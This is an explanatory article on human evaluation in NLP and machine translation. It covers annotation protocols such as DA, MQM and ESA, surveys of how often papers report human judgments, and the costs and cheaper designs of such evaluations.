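# Why human evaluation is scarce in NLP and text generation papers, and how ad-hoc annotation protocols undermine reproducibility

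## What a human evaluation is and what its protocol must specify

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that deals with human language. It includes machine translation and text generation, in which a program writes summaries, answers, stories or reports. Researchers who build a new system need to show that its output is better than earlier systems' output. This is hard because most inputs have many acceptable outputs. For example, two good translators will often translate the same sentence differently.

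Papers use three kinds of test. An automatic metric is a program that scores outputs without a person. The best known, BLEU, counts how many short word sequences an output shares with a human-written reference text, while newer metrics such as COMET are trained on past human ratings. In a human evaluation, people judge the outputs, and the researchers use those judgments to score or rank the systems. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to rate or compare outputs in place of a person. *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023) describes an LLM judge that closely follows a human procedure, marking translation errors and calculating a score from the weights used for human raters.

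Researchers check automatic metrics and LLM judges against human judgment because the goal of text generation is text that is valuable to people (Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao, 2020, *Evaluation of Text Generation*). To test a metric, its developers collect human scores for a set of outputs, run the metric on the same outputs and measure how closely the two agree. This is called meta-evaluation. Word-overlap metrics correlate weakly or inconsistently with human ratings, according to *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* (2026). Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, adds that a language model can now write better than the author of the reference text, in which case closeness to the reference no longer indicates quality. LLM judges can work without a reference, but Reiter observes that they seem to work in some cases and not in others, and that many researchers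 never check. Checking them also requires human judgments, and Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, argue that a poorly documented human evaluation cannot serve as the standard for that check.

### The parts of a protocol

An annotation protocol specifies who judges what in a human evaluation, under which instructions, on which scale, and how the researchers combine the judgments. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026), a paper about a software tool for running such evaluations, distinguishes the protocol from the interface, meaning the screens on which raters work. The same protocol can run in different interfaces. Ten bilingual raters used one protocol in both Pearmut and an older tool, Appraise, and the three sets of translations ranked in the same order in each. The best set averaged 95.4 out of 100 in Pearmut and 91.9 in Appraise, with overlapping margins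 of error. The order was easy to recover because the three sets differed widely in quality by design.

Several groups have drawn up checklists of what a protocol contains. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) lists twenty questions from a datasheet for human evaluations. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, record 22 properties of each experiment. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, use 26 categories and treat ten attributes, including recruitment, training, pay and the number of raters, as relevant to every annotation task. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) defines a single experiment as an evaluation of one set of directly comparable systems under one design, so a paper with two human studies needs two descriptions.

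An item is one thing a rater judges, such as a translated sentence, a whole document or a pair of summaries. A team repeating the evaluation needs to know how many items there were, how the researchers drew them from the test data, and whether raters judged every system on the same ones. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, found that comparisons between systems are more accurate when raters judge every system on the same items. The protocol should also specify how much surrounding text raters saw, because a rater who sees one sentence alone cannot notice that its pronoun clashes with the previous paragraph.

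Raters may be crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online), students, professional translators or the paper's own authors. Their language skills and background can change the outcome. For example, Kunilovskaya and colleagues note that the results of evaluating AI-written poetry may depend on how well the raters know the language. Training and pay affect who can do the work and what it costs. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) say that experts trained in error classification cost up to twice as much as translators or bilingual speakers.

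The instructions describe the raters' task and should define the quality criterion, which is the property being judged. Celikyilmaz and colleagues define fluency as a quality of the output alone, covering grammar, spelling, word choice and style. Adequacy is how much of the original meaning a translation preserves. If the instructions don't define such terms, each rater uses their own definition.

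The protocol must also specify the response format. Raters can score outputs one at a time or choose between them. Choosing sometimes gives higher agreement but does not show whether the preferred output is good. On a rating scale, the wording of the labels matters. *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022) describes a 1 to 5 scale from the 1990s on which 3 meant "much meaning" for adequacy and "non-native English" for fluency.

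The protocol must also specify how many judgments each item receives and how items are assigned to raters. Zouhar and Kocmi point out that under random assignment, a pessimistic rater may see one system more often than another and lower that system's score. Freitag and colleagues guarded against this by giving each rater the outputs of all ten systems for the same documents, unlabelled and in random order. They collected three judgments per segment (a sentence or short passage).

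Some raters click through without reading, so researchers set rules for excluding them. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) describes the usual check, which is to mix deliberately damaged translations in with the real ones. A careful rater should score the damaged ones lower. Reiter mentions a newer worry, that crowd workers may have a language model do the rating.

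Aggregation turns the remaining judgments into one number per system. A plain average is the simplest method. A common alternative first adjusts for harsh and lenient raters by computing

z = (x − m) / s,

where x is the rater's score for an item, m is that rater's mean over all their scores and s is their standard deviation. A 70 from a rater with mean 80 and deviation 10 becomes −1, and a 70 from a rater with mean 50 and deviation 20 becomes +1. The choice can move a system up or down the table. Freitag and colleagues show both versions for English–German ratings from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, whose organisers rank competing systems. The system Online-A came fifth of ten on raw averages and eighth on z-scores.

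Last, a statistical test estimates whether the gap between two systems is larger than chance alone would produce. The right test depends on the design. Kocmi and colleagues used a test for independent samples to keep their results comparable with an earlier campaign's, but they advise others to use a paired test when raters judge all systems on the same segments.

### Three protocols for translation

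Machine translation has three protocols with established names. One is Direct Assessment (DA), in which the rater scores each output from 0 to 100, usually with a slider. *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Graham et al., 2013) studied such scales and ways to control the quality of crowd workers' ratings.

In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the rater highlights each error and assigns it a category, such as accuracy or fluency, and a severity. The researchers, rather than the rater, then compute the score from these labels. In the version by Freitag and colleagues, the penalty is 5 points for most major errors, 1 for most minor errors, 0.1 for minor punctuation errors, and 25 for a segment too garbled to analyse.

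Error Span Annotation (ESA) combines the two. The rater highlights errors and marks their severity but not their category, then gives a score from 0 to 100 with the marked errors in view.

An example from Kocmi and colleagues shows the difference. A system translated the German sentence "Sie haben gestern das Treffen wieder verschoben" as "He postponed the meeting again yesterday." The subject is wrong because "Sie haben" means "they have" or, politely, "you have". The judgments below are invented, but the MQM penalty follows the published weights.

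| Protocol | What the rater records | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DA | A slider position | 70 of 100 |
| MQM | "He": accuracy, mistranslation, major | 5 penalty points (0 is perfect, 25 the worst) |
| ESA | "He": major; then a slider position | 65 of 100 |

If two of three MQM raters call the error major and the third calls it minor, the segment scores (5 + 5 + 1) / 3, or about 3.7. With the weight of 10 that the MQM standard recommends for major errors, the same judgments give 7. Counting errors can also penalise one mistake twice. In another example from Kocmi and colleagues, one wrong verb choice in German affected two separate words, and the rater marked both. Kocmi and colleagues rank systems by the slider score rather than the error count for this reason, and because penalty points add up in longer segments.

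Evaluations that use the same named protocol can still be run differently. In *Achieving Human Parity*, DA raters compared the translation with the source, so they had to know both languages. *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* (2019) describes DA at WMT, where raters compared the translation with a reference and needed only one language. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) also used a reference. The choice between source and reference could change the verdict on a correct translation of the sentence above. If the reference reads "You postponed the meeting again yesterday", a rater who cannot see the German may mark down "They postponed the meeting again yesterday", which is just as faithful.

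### What a one-line description leaves out

Many papers use a protocol of their own and describe it briefly. An invented but typical line reads: "Three annotators rated 100 outputs for fluency from 1 to 5." A second team that wanted to run this evaluation again would have to guess at least the following:

- whether the 100 outputs are the total or the number per system, and whether the authors picked them at random
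- whether each annotator rated all 100, giving 300 judgments, or the three split them, giving 100
- who the annotators were, whether they were native speakers, and what training and pay they received
- whether they knew which system wrote which output
- what the authors told them "fluency" means, and whether a grammatical but stilted sentence loses points
- whether they saw the source text, which could let errors of meaning leak into a fluency score
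- what the five points stand for, and whether 5 is the best
- whether the authors discarded any ratings, how they combined the rest, and which statistical test they ran, if any

A wrong guess about whether raters saw the source changes what the experiment measures, while one about pay may do little harm.

A fuller description need not be long. *A Comparison of Approaches to Document-level Machine Translation* (2021) explains its protocol in a few short paragraphs. Raters saw the source document and scored correctness and completeness from 1 to 100, without knowing the systems' identities. Each translation received three judgments. The researchers standardised scores per rater and drew 200 examples at random from the standard test set. Even a good description is not quite enough for a rerun. When Belz and colleagues checked whether outsiders could rerun an experiment, they also looked for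 the system outputs raters had judged and the form they had filled in.

### Agreement, repeatability and reproducibility

Inter-rater agreement is how often the raters in one study give the same judgments. Raw agreement can mislead because raters agree on some items by chance. Suppose two raters each call 80% of outputs fluent. By chance alone, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of outputs. If they actually agree on 84%, Cohen's kappa, a common measure that corrects for chance, is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

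Belz and colleagues also call an experiment repeatable if someone can run it again with an identical design, and an evaluation reproducible if doing so gives the same results or findings. Results are the scores, whose spread researchers can measure with a statistic called CV\*, and findings are conclusions such as which system is better. Every score may shift by half a point in a repeat while the ranking of the systems stays the same.

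High agreement among the raters in one study does not show that a repeat of the study would produce the same results. The raters share instructions, training, items and often an employer, and a repeat could change any of these. For example, three students who practised together may all give stilted sentences a 4, while three professional editors may all give them a 2. Kocmi and colleagues found a milder disagreement in practice when they ran ESA twice on the same translations. Eight bilingual annotators marked an average of 0.45 errors per segment, and ten translators from another vendor marked 1.00, yet the translators gave the higher average score, 84.5 against 81.8.

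Low agreement is also hard to interpret. Mei and colleagues note that it can come from unclear instructions or from a question on which reasonable people differ. The ranking of systems may still be stable if individual disagreements cancel out over many items.

### The argument under test

In *Pearmut*, released in January 2026, Zouhar and Kocmi write that human evaluation in papers "is scarce" and that, where it does take place, it often follows "an ad-hoc non-standard annotation protocol that is poorly documented". They argue that this "makes it irreproducible, unauditable and increases annotation noise, making the study inconclusive". They blame the effort of setting up an evaluation and the lack of a default choice. They have a stake in this diagnosis, since they offer a tool that removes the effort and supplies the default.

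Scarcity is a matter of counting papers. The rest of the argument contains three claims about cause and effect:

1. Undescribed means unrepeatable. If a paper does not state its protocol, nobody else can run it again. This holds for good and bad protocols alike, and full documentation would cure it even for an unusual design.
2. Non-standard means incomparable. A fluency score of 4.1 out of 5 in one paper and a DA score of 78 in another do not sit on a common scale, however carefully both teams worked and wrote.
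3. Weak design means noisy. Too few items or careless raters give scores that chance can easily move, and neither documentation nor a standard protocol prevents this.

The three claims need different evidence. For example, Zouhar and Kocmi support the sentence by citing the study by Freitag and colleagues, which compared WMT's official ratings with MQM judgments by professional translators and found substantially different rankings. Because WMT's procedure was documented and not ad hoc, the study bears on the third claim, about design and raters, but does not test the other two.

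## How many papers report human judgments

Human evaluation is rarer in translation papers than in papers on most other kinds of text generation. Surveys find it in roughly a tenth to a third of translation papers, and usually in about half of generation papers, sometimes more, although the generation share fell in 2025. Each figure should be read alongside its sample and counting rules, because surveyors can get very different percentages from the same papers depending on which ones they exclude and what they count as human evaluation.

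Most of the papers in these surveys appeared at conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics. These include its annual meeting (ACL), its regional meetings (NAACL, EACL and AACL) and a conference on empirical methods (EMNLP). Text generation also has its own small conference, INLG.

### Translation

Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, made the largest manual count. They searched the titles of conference papers from 2010 to 2020 for "MT" or "translation" and kept the 769 that compared the translation quality of at least two systems. For each paper, they recorded whether people had judged the output. They counted only judgments of the whole text, excluding checks for one type of error, but a paper with several comparisons needed a human evaluation of only one.

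Marie and colleagues chart the share of papers with human evaluation for each year but give no overall figure. Kocmi (2022) puts the overall share at less than 10% in the lecture slides *MT Evaluation*. Zouhar and Kocmi write in their introduction that more than 90% of the 769 papers had no human evaluation, and in their appendix that at most 15% had one. Both can be true if 15% was the highest share in a single year.

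Marie and colleagues found that 74.3% of the papers used only BLEU, with no other metric and no human judges, so at most 25.7% could have included human evaluation. In 2019 and 2020 the BLEU-only share was 82.1%, so at most 39 of the 218 papers from those two years had people judge the translations.

They also give an example of how a paper that reports only BLEU can be wrong. In the 2020 WMT competition, human judges ranked the Japanese–English system Tohoku-AIP-NTT first, although it scored 25.5 BLEU and its rival NiuTrans scored 26.6. Most papers would treat that 1.1-point gap as good evidence that NiuTrans was better.

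Zouhar and Kocmi made a smaller count for 2025. They took all 108 papers with "Translation" or "MT" in the title from NAACL, ACL and EMNLP, including Findings, a companion series to the main programme. They left out WMT and IWSLT, a conference on spoken language translation, because papers there sometimes rely on human judgments collected by the organisers of a shared competition. Zouhar and Kocmi found a human evaluation, however small, in 26 papers and none in 55, and decided that the other 27 did not require one.

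Human evaluation was needed but missing in 55 papers, which is 51% of all 108 and 68% of those that needed it. The introduction uses the 68% figure but gives the base as 82 papers, although the 26 with human evaluation and the 55 without add up to 81. Using 82 changes the figure only slightly, to 67%.

Deciding which papers need human judges matters more. The 27 exempt papers include surveys, papers about metrics, and papers that matched the title search without translating between human languages, such as one on turning questions into database queries. At least two of the 27 are about methods of human evaluation. Some of the 55 "missing" papers, meanwhile, look as if they could have been exempt. Judging by their titles:

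- one is about extracting information across languages
- two ask whether translating the input helps a language model with other tasks
- one deals with training data for programs that estimate translation quality
- one is about measuring delay in live speech translation
- one explores a network of word translations

Without these six, 49 of 75 papers (65%) would lack human evaluation, so the 68% figure is fairly robust to disputes over individual papers.

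A third count comes from *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026), a much larger survey of generation research that includes translation. The survey used language models to process 14,171 papers published at ACL, EMNLP, NAACL and INLG from 2020 to 2025, and kept the 3,334 that dealt with the 30 most common generation tasks. About a quarter of those were on translation, and only 26% of the translation papers had a human evaluation.

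These counts suggest that human evaluation has become more common in translation research since the 2010s, but part of the difference comes from how the papers were counted. Zouhar and Kocmi label the kind of evaluation in each of their 26 papers, and three of these evaluations (a terminology check, an analysis of invented content and a sorting of errors in idioms) would probably fail the whole-text rule that Marie and colleagues applied. Another three papers study users or propose a metric, and would probably have been left out of the older sample, which required a comparison of systems. Not counting these six, the 2025 share is 20 of 78, or 26%. That is still well above 10%, so some of the rise is probably real, but about three papers in four would still lack a human evaluation.

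### Generation

Formal evaluation came late to text generation. Reiter recalls that none of the 25 papers at the 1990 generation conference included a structured quantitative test of a hypothesis. By 2010, evaluation habits in machine translation and text generation had diverged. Translation researchers expected papers to use BLEU, and human evaluation had become unusual at ACL conferences, though WMT kept it. Generation researchers insisted on human evaluation and could cite studies suggesting that automatic metrics were unreliable for their work.

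Cano and Bojar (2020), in *Human or Machine*, sorted the papers from five INLG conferences between 2014 and 2019 into four groups: automatic evaluation only, human evaluation only, both, and none. The last group is mostly surveys, proposals for shared tasks and similar papers that did not test the quality of generated text. The shares below combine the human-only papers with those that used both.

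| INLG conference | All papers | With human evaluation | Share of all papers | Share of papers with any evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 25 | 13 | 52% | 81% |
| 2016 | 44 | 17 | 39% | 59% |
| 2017 | 42 | 15 | 36% | 60% |
| 2018 | 63 | 28 | 44% | 67% |
| 2019 | 73 | 31 | 42% | 58% |

Cano and Bojar emphasise that the share of papers with only human evaluation fell from 32% to 11%. Over the same period, the share with both human and automatic evaluation rose from 20% to 31.5%, which offsets about half of that decline. The combined share fluctuates without a clear trend after 2014, and its high starting point comes from only 25 papers. The share with only automatic evaluation rose from 12% to 30%.

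*Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtová, Mahamood et al., 2024) reviews 110 papers from 2023, all 36 from the INLG main track and 74 from the generation track at ACL. Of these, 59 included a human evaluation. That is 57% or 58% of the papers that evaluated a generation system, depending on whether there were 104 or 102 of them. The text says 102, but the printed share of 56.73% implies 104. The other counts also point to 104, since 98 papers used automatic metrics and 53 used both automatic metrics and human evaluation (98 + 59 − 53 = 104).

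Long summaries are an exception. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers and preprints from June 2018 to September 2022, chosen by dataset rather than by title or conference. Each tested a summarization system on at least one of eight datasets whose summaries average 150 words or more, such as abstracts of medical articles or summaries of government reports. Of the 162 papers, 101 (62%) had no human evaluation, 17 had people judge only short summaries from other datasets, and 44 (27%) had people judge the long summaries.

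Krishna and colleagues therefore report that 62% of the papers have no human evaluation, and 73% have none that covers the long summaries the papers are about. The second group includes 17 papers that most other surveys would have counted as having a human evaluation. (Their introduction gives this group as 119 papers, but the 101 papers with no human evaluation and these 17 add up to 118.)

#### The trend from 2023 to 2025

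The largest count for generation without translation comes from Mei and colleagues, who started with 9,172 papers published from 2023 to 2025 at ACL, EMNLP, NAACL, EACL and AACL. Three language models voted on whether each paper studied long-form generation and whether people assessed the output. "Long-form" here means any free-form text except translation and code. By these votes, 3,620 papers studied long-form generation, and 1,891 of those (52%) had people assess the output.

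Mei and colleagues list the counts by conference. Added up by year, they look like this:

| Year | All papers | Long-form generation | Of these, with human evaluation | Share of long-form papers | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,314 | 731 | 446 | 61% | 19% |
| 2024 | 2,810 | 871 | 573 | 66% | 20% |
| 2025 | 4,048 | 2,018 | 872 | 43% | 22% |

The number of papers with human evaluation nearly doubled in two years. Their share of long-form papers still fell by about a third between 2024 and 2025, because the number of long-form papers more than doubled in a single year.

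The share dropped at all three conferences that appear in both years: from 69% to 48% at NAACL, from 64% to 44% at ACL and from 67% to 41% at EMNLP. The mix of conferences therefore does not explain the overall fall, although EACL and AACL are missing from the 2025 data.

A change in the kinds of papers that generate text may explain some of the decline. Long-form generation made up 31% of all papers in 2024 and 50% in 2025. As language models spread, more papers produce free-form text even if writing quality is not their main subject. In a sample that Mei and colleagues checked by hand, 26 papers were on safety and "jailbreaking" (getting a model to break its own rules), the same number as on summarization. If many of the new papers are of this kind, the share could fall without any change in how researchers evaluate summaries or stories. The last column of the table fits this explanation,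 since human evaluations of long-form text kept pace with the growth of the conferences.

Yang and colleagues find a smaller decline using a narrower definition, which excludes tasks that amount to classification and tasks whose output a program can check, such as code generation. Among their 3,334 papers, the share with human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025.

They also ran a regression to separate the effect of the year from those of the task, the conference and the use of an LLM judge. With those three factors held constant, a 2025 paper was 0.86 times as likely as a 2020 paper to include a human evaluation. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.74 to 1.00, so the evidence for a decline is borderline. None of the years from 2021 to 2024 differed significantly from 2020.

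Both surveys therefore place the fall in 2025, and both arrive at 43% for that year. The match is partly a coincidence, because Yang and colleagues include translation and Mei and colleagues do not. So far the surveys show only a one-year drop, which could be temporary.

### Errors in the automatic counts

These two large surveys used language models to sort papers, and nobody read every paper, so the figures depend on how accurately the models sorted them. To check this, Mei and colleagues read 356 of the 1,891 papers the models had accepted and found that 72 (20%) failed at least one of the two tests. They also read 50 long-form papers that the models had rejected for lacking a human evaluation, and found that 3 (6%) did have one.

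Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimated number of papers with human evaluation from 1,891 to roughly 1,610. If 284 of every 356 papers the models accepted contain human evaluation, about 1,509 of the 1,891 do. If 6% of the 1,729 rejected papers also contain it, that adds another 104.

The corrected share depends on which test the 72 papers failed, and Mei and colleagues do not give that breakdown. There are three simple cases:

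- If all 72 lacked a human evaluation, the base stays at 3,620 papers and the share falls from 52% to 45%.
- If all 72 were not about long-form generation, similar papers should leave the base as well, and the share is about 50%.
- If the models also let in papers that were not long-form at the same rate among those without human evaluation, the base shrinks further and the share rises to about 56%.

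"About half" is thus a fair summary, but the 52% is not precise to the nearest point.

The drop in 2025 is better supported. Under the first correction, which lowers the figures most, the yearly shares become 51%, 55% and 38%. To bring 2025 up to the corrected level of 2024, the models would have to have missed human evaluations in more than a third of the 1,146 long-form papers they rejected that year. Only 50 papers were checked, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 17%, which is still well below a third. A remaining weakness is that the correction assumes the same error rates every year, but the 356 papers included none from 2023 or from EMNLP 2025.

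Yang and colleagues tested their models on 110 papers. Two researchers read each paper, and a third settled disagreements. The models' combined answer on whether a paper had a human evaluation matched the researchers' verdict 90% of the time, about as often as the two researchers matched each other (92%). The models missed no human evaluations, but a quarter of their "yes" answers were wrong.

Most of those errors came from papers that the researchers did not consider generation papers. When the models' labels matched the researchers' on whether a paper was a generation paper, their labels for human evaluation also matched 96% of the time. The later restriction to 30 tasks removed many of the doubtful papers. Any remaining error probably makes the published shares slightly too high.

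### Why the figures range so widely

The shares above range from under 10% to 81%. Four of the surveys show that the choice of denominator alone can change a share substantially.

| Survey | Narrower base | Share with human evaluation | Wider base | Share with human evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zouhar and Kocmi | 81 translation papers that needed it | 32% | all 108 title matches | 24% |
| Cano and Bojar | 165 INLG papers with any evaluation | 63% | all 247 INLG papers | 42% |
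| Schmidtová and colleagues | 104 papers with any evaluation | 57% | all 110 papers read | 54% |
| Mei and colleagues | 3,620 long-form papers | 52% | all 9,172 papers | 21% |

The narrower base is usually better for judging research practice, because it leaves out papers such as survey articles and competition proposals, which have no system outputs for raters to judge. But it gives the surveyor more discretion over which papers to exclude. The wide base avoids that decision and instead measures how often a reader of the proceedings will come across human judgments. In the row for Mei and colleagues, the wide-base figure understates that frequency, because it counts only human evaluations of long-form text.

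A survey's search method affects which papers it includes. A title search for "translation" misses translation papers without that word in their titles and picks up papers about programming languages. Krishna and colleagues searched by dataset, which brought in preprints and papers from machine learning conferences. Mei and colleagues searched for words such as "dialogue" and "conversation" anywhere in a paper. This search kept 92% of the papers, so the language models did nearly all of the selection.

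The surveys also define human evaluation differently. Marie and colleagues required a judgment of the whole translation. Mei and colleagues accepted any use of people to assess model outputs, including to build a test set or check an LLM judge. They could count a paper whose authors looked over a few dozen answers to see whether an LLM judge was sensible. In all of these surveys, a paper with one small human evaluation counts the same as a paper with several large ones, so the figures could stay flat even if the amount of judging per paper shrank.

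The conference seems to matter less than Reiter's history might suggest. In Yang and colleagues' regression, INLG papers were 1.08 times as likely as ACL papers to have a human evaluation, but the interval of 0.91 to 1.28 is compatible with no difference. EMNLP and NAACL were also indistinguishable from ACL. If generation researchers still adhere to human evaluation more than others do, the difference now appears between tasks rather than conferences.

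### Whether "scarce" fits both translation and generation

Comparing a translation survey with a generation survey mixes real differences with differences in method. The survey by Yang and colleagues avoids this problem because it used the same models and the same questions for every paper. Each of the following ratios from their regression compares papers on a task with papers not on that task, holding year, conference, the other tasks and LLM-judge use constant.

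| Task | Likelihood of a human evaluation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | 0.49 times | 0.42 to 0.56 |
| Question answering | 0.51 times | 0.43 to 0.61 |
| Summarization | 1.15 times | 1.02 to 1.30 |
| Dialogue | 1.16 times | 1.02 to 1.31 |

A ratio of 0.49 means that translation papers are about half as likely as otherwise similar papers to report a human evaluation. The interval is far from 1, and the difference is much larger than the one between 2020 and 2025. Of the factors in the regression, the task best predicts whether a paper reports human judgments.

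The use of human evaluation varies among generation tasks, however. Question answering resembles translation, and Yang and colleagues report that its use of human evaluation has dropped steeply since 2023, with smaller drops in dialogue and summarization. Within summarization, the rate also varies with length. Summarization has slightly more human evaluation than average in this survey, yet Krishna and colleagues found that only 27% of papers on long summaries used it. The two results are compatible because the second survey excluded most summarization datasets and included preprints and papers from other conferences.

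Human evaluation is scarce in translation papers. Even on the most favourable count, two thirds of the papers that needed a human evaluation had none. Zouhar and Kocmi call it scarce in papers generally, but all their evidence comes from translation.

"Scarce" is too strong a word for human evaluation in text generation as a whole. By most counts, a majority of generation papers in 2023 and 2024 included one, and the share is still near half after correcting for classifier error. By 2025 human evaluation was no longer the norm. In the uncorrected count by Mei and colleagues, 872 long-form papers from that year had people assess the output and 1,146 did not.

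## Why papers leave human evaluation out

Researchers have proposed five main reasons why papers omit human evaluation: it costs too much, suitable raters are hard to find, the software takes effort to set up, automatic scores seem good enough, and reviewers do not insist on it. Zouhar and Kocmi mention the first four but test only the set-up effort, in a trial of their own tool.

In *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation*, Zhou, Daumé and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 people from 12 organisations who build or study text generation systems, then surveyed 61 practitioners. In the survey, they asked respondents to rank the resources that most limited their evaluations.

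| Limiting resource | Share who ranked it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Relevant datasets | 59% |
| Expert raters | 50% |
| Ability to deploy the system | 42% |
| Paid crowd work | 37% |
| Relevant metrics | 36% |

Few respondents put computing power or engineering resources in their top three.

These answers are only indirect evidence on why human evaluation is missing, because the question covered evaluation of every kind. The survey also mostly reached people who already use human evaluation, with 89% of respondents saying they always or often used some form of it. With 61 respondents, a share of 50% has a margin of error of about 12 points. Most respondents worked on English, and all answered before LLM judges became common. Volunteers may also care more about evaluation than their colleagues do. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of 155 researchers, acknowledges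 a similar bias towards people who were already worried about its topic.

The 89% is far above the share of papers that report human judgments, partly because "some form" includes reading the outputs oneself. In the survey, 77% always or often did this, but only 38% of them regularly followed a formal method. Many teams therefore read their systems' output without producing an evaluation they could publish.

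### Cost

The rater time that an evaluation needs is

time = systems × items × judgments per item × seconds per judgment.

For the last term, Zouhar and Kocmi's trial with ten raters gives a mean of 124 seconds per "item" for ESA in Pearmut. The paper does not define an item, but it was almost certainly a screen with three segments, which means one translated segment took about 41 seconds. Each rater completed 18 such screens across the trial's two tools, at an average of 135 seconds per item, and a session lasted about an hour. Eighteen screens at that speed take 40 minutes, while 54 separate translations would take two hours. The sample configuration files in the paper's appendix also treat a whole document as one item.

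Suppose a team compares four systems on 200 segments in one language pair and collects three judgments of each translation:

4 × 200 × 3 × (124 / 3) s = 99,200 s, or about 28 hours.

If the 200 items are three-segment documents instead, the time is 4 × 200 × 3 × 124 s, or about 83 hours.

Pay varies widely. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), a study of how prompt wording affects test scores, paid three students $75 each for about six hours of rating, or $12.50 an hour. The other rate below, $50 an hour for a professional translator, is an assumption.

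| Items | Rater time | At $12.50 an hour | At $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 segments | 28 hours | $340 | $1,380 |
| 200 three-segment documents | 83 hours | $1,030 | $4,130 |

These sums leave out training, platform fees, discarded ratings and attention checks. Each further language pair adds the same amount again.

Simpler judgments cost much less. The students in *Flaw or Artifact?* only had to decide whether a model's answer matched a known correct one. They made 10,800 judgments in about 18 hours, or one every six seconds, for $225. Judging a long summary against its source would take far longer.

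#### Whether cost stops people

Published human evaluations are rarely expensive. When Belz and colleagues selected evaluations to rerun, they excluded six of 131 papers, or roughly 5%, because they estimated the cost at more than $2,000. They excluded nine more because the evaluations followed participants over a long period or needed specialists such as doctors, and kept the other 116.

Cost may deter many teams even if few published evaluations are expensive, because a study that nobody could afford never becomes a paper. Suppose 100 teams consider a human evaluation, and 40 of them would need more than $2,000. If 38 of those 40 give up and the other 60 teams go ahead, the literature contains 62 evaluations, of which two (3%) are expensive. The published share would be the same if cost deterred nobody and only 3% of planned evaluations were expensive. To tell these cases apart, we would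 need data on evaluations that teams planned but dropped.

Some teams evidently scale human evaluation down rather than leave it out. *Better than Random* (2024) counts 270 papers in which people judged only part of the test set, and attributes this to labour and cost. It proposes a method for choosing a small sample that is more reliable than a random one.

Practitioners' own accounts moderately support cost as a reason for omitting human evaluation. In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, 37% of respondents reported insufficient access to paid crowd work "due to cost, availability, time, or any other reason". The share was higher among academics (45%) than among others (30%), which fits with tighter academic budgets. Zhou and colleagues call this item "crowdsourcing costs", but because the option also covered other reasons, the share who meant money is unknown and is at most 37%.

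A better survey would ask about these barriers separately. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) does, with individual ratings for funding, time, access to participants, ethics approval and acceptance at respondents' usual venues. However, its respondents work on AI safety and ethics, not text generation.

#### Cheaper protocols

The cost of human evaluation depends on the protocol. Kocmi and colleagues timed ESA and MQM on English–German translations from 12 systems and one human translator. Averaging each rater's median time gives 34 seconds per segment for ESA and 49 for MQM, while pooling all the times gives 29 and 38. Because the MQM experts earned twice the ESA raters' wage, each segment cost 2.6 to 2.9 times as much to annotate with MQM as with ESA.

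ESA, the cheaper protocol, ranked the translation systems as well as MQM did. Kocmi and colleagues used WMT's own MQM ratings as the standard. ESA and their new run of MQM each ordered 74 of the 78 pairs of systems the same way as the standard. This comparison should have favoured MQM, since the standard was itself a set of MQM ratings.

The evidence on consistency is more mixed. Kocmi and colleagues report higher agreement for ESA than for MQM on every measure, both between raters and when the same raters repeated the task two months later. But their table shows that MQM raters matched their earlier judgments better on one rank correlation (0.207 against 0.149). The comparison between raters is also uneven, because the two ESA runs used the same interface and the two MQM runs did not.

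The case for ESA over DA is weaker. WMT's DA ratings, which used a version of the scale with more descriptive labels, matched the standard less well than ESA did. But WMT had collected them in a separate campaign, so the difference could come from the raters as well as the protocol. Kocmi and colleagues had no timings for DA and only estimated that an MQM judgment can cost up to ten times as much as a DA judgment. The experiment does not settle whether a team with a fixed budget should collect more DA ratings or fewer ESA ratings. It also covers only one language pair, and the people who ran it had designed ESA.

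#### Pre-filled error marks

Another way to save time is to have a program find the errors first. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, had GPT-4 mark suspected errors in each translation. The program marked too many errors rather than too few, because a rater can delete a false alarm faster than search for a missed error. Twenty-one professional translators corrected the marks and then gave each translation the usual score from 0 to 100.

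The paper's abstract emphasises a drop in time per marked error from 71 to 31 seconds. Most of that drop came from raters ending up with more than three times as many marked errors. The time per segment, which determines the cost, fell only about 10%, from 58 to 52 seconds.

Skipping the segments in which GPT-4 finds no errors saves more time. GPT-4 found none in 24% of segments, and in 88% of those the raters added none either. When Zouhar and colleagues gave that 24% a perfect score without consulting a rater, only one pair of systems changed order. If both savings apply in full, the 28 hours in the example above fall to about 19.

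Studies may also need fewer ratings, because raters who started from the same marks agreed more. The correlation between two raters' scores rose from 0.38 to 0.53. Zouhar and colleagues estimate that 2,000 assisted ratings would rank systems as accurately as 2,500 ordinary ones.

The risk is that raters simply accept the program's marks. To test this, Zouhar and colleagues inserted damaged translations and left the damage unmarked. Assisted raters marked the damage in 71% of cases, compared with 56% for unassisted raters, so they were still reading the text. But their scores were less reliable. They scored the damaged version lower than the original in 76% of cases, compared with 86% for unassisted raters.

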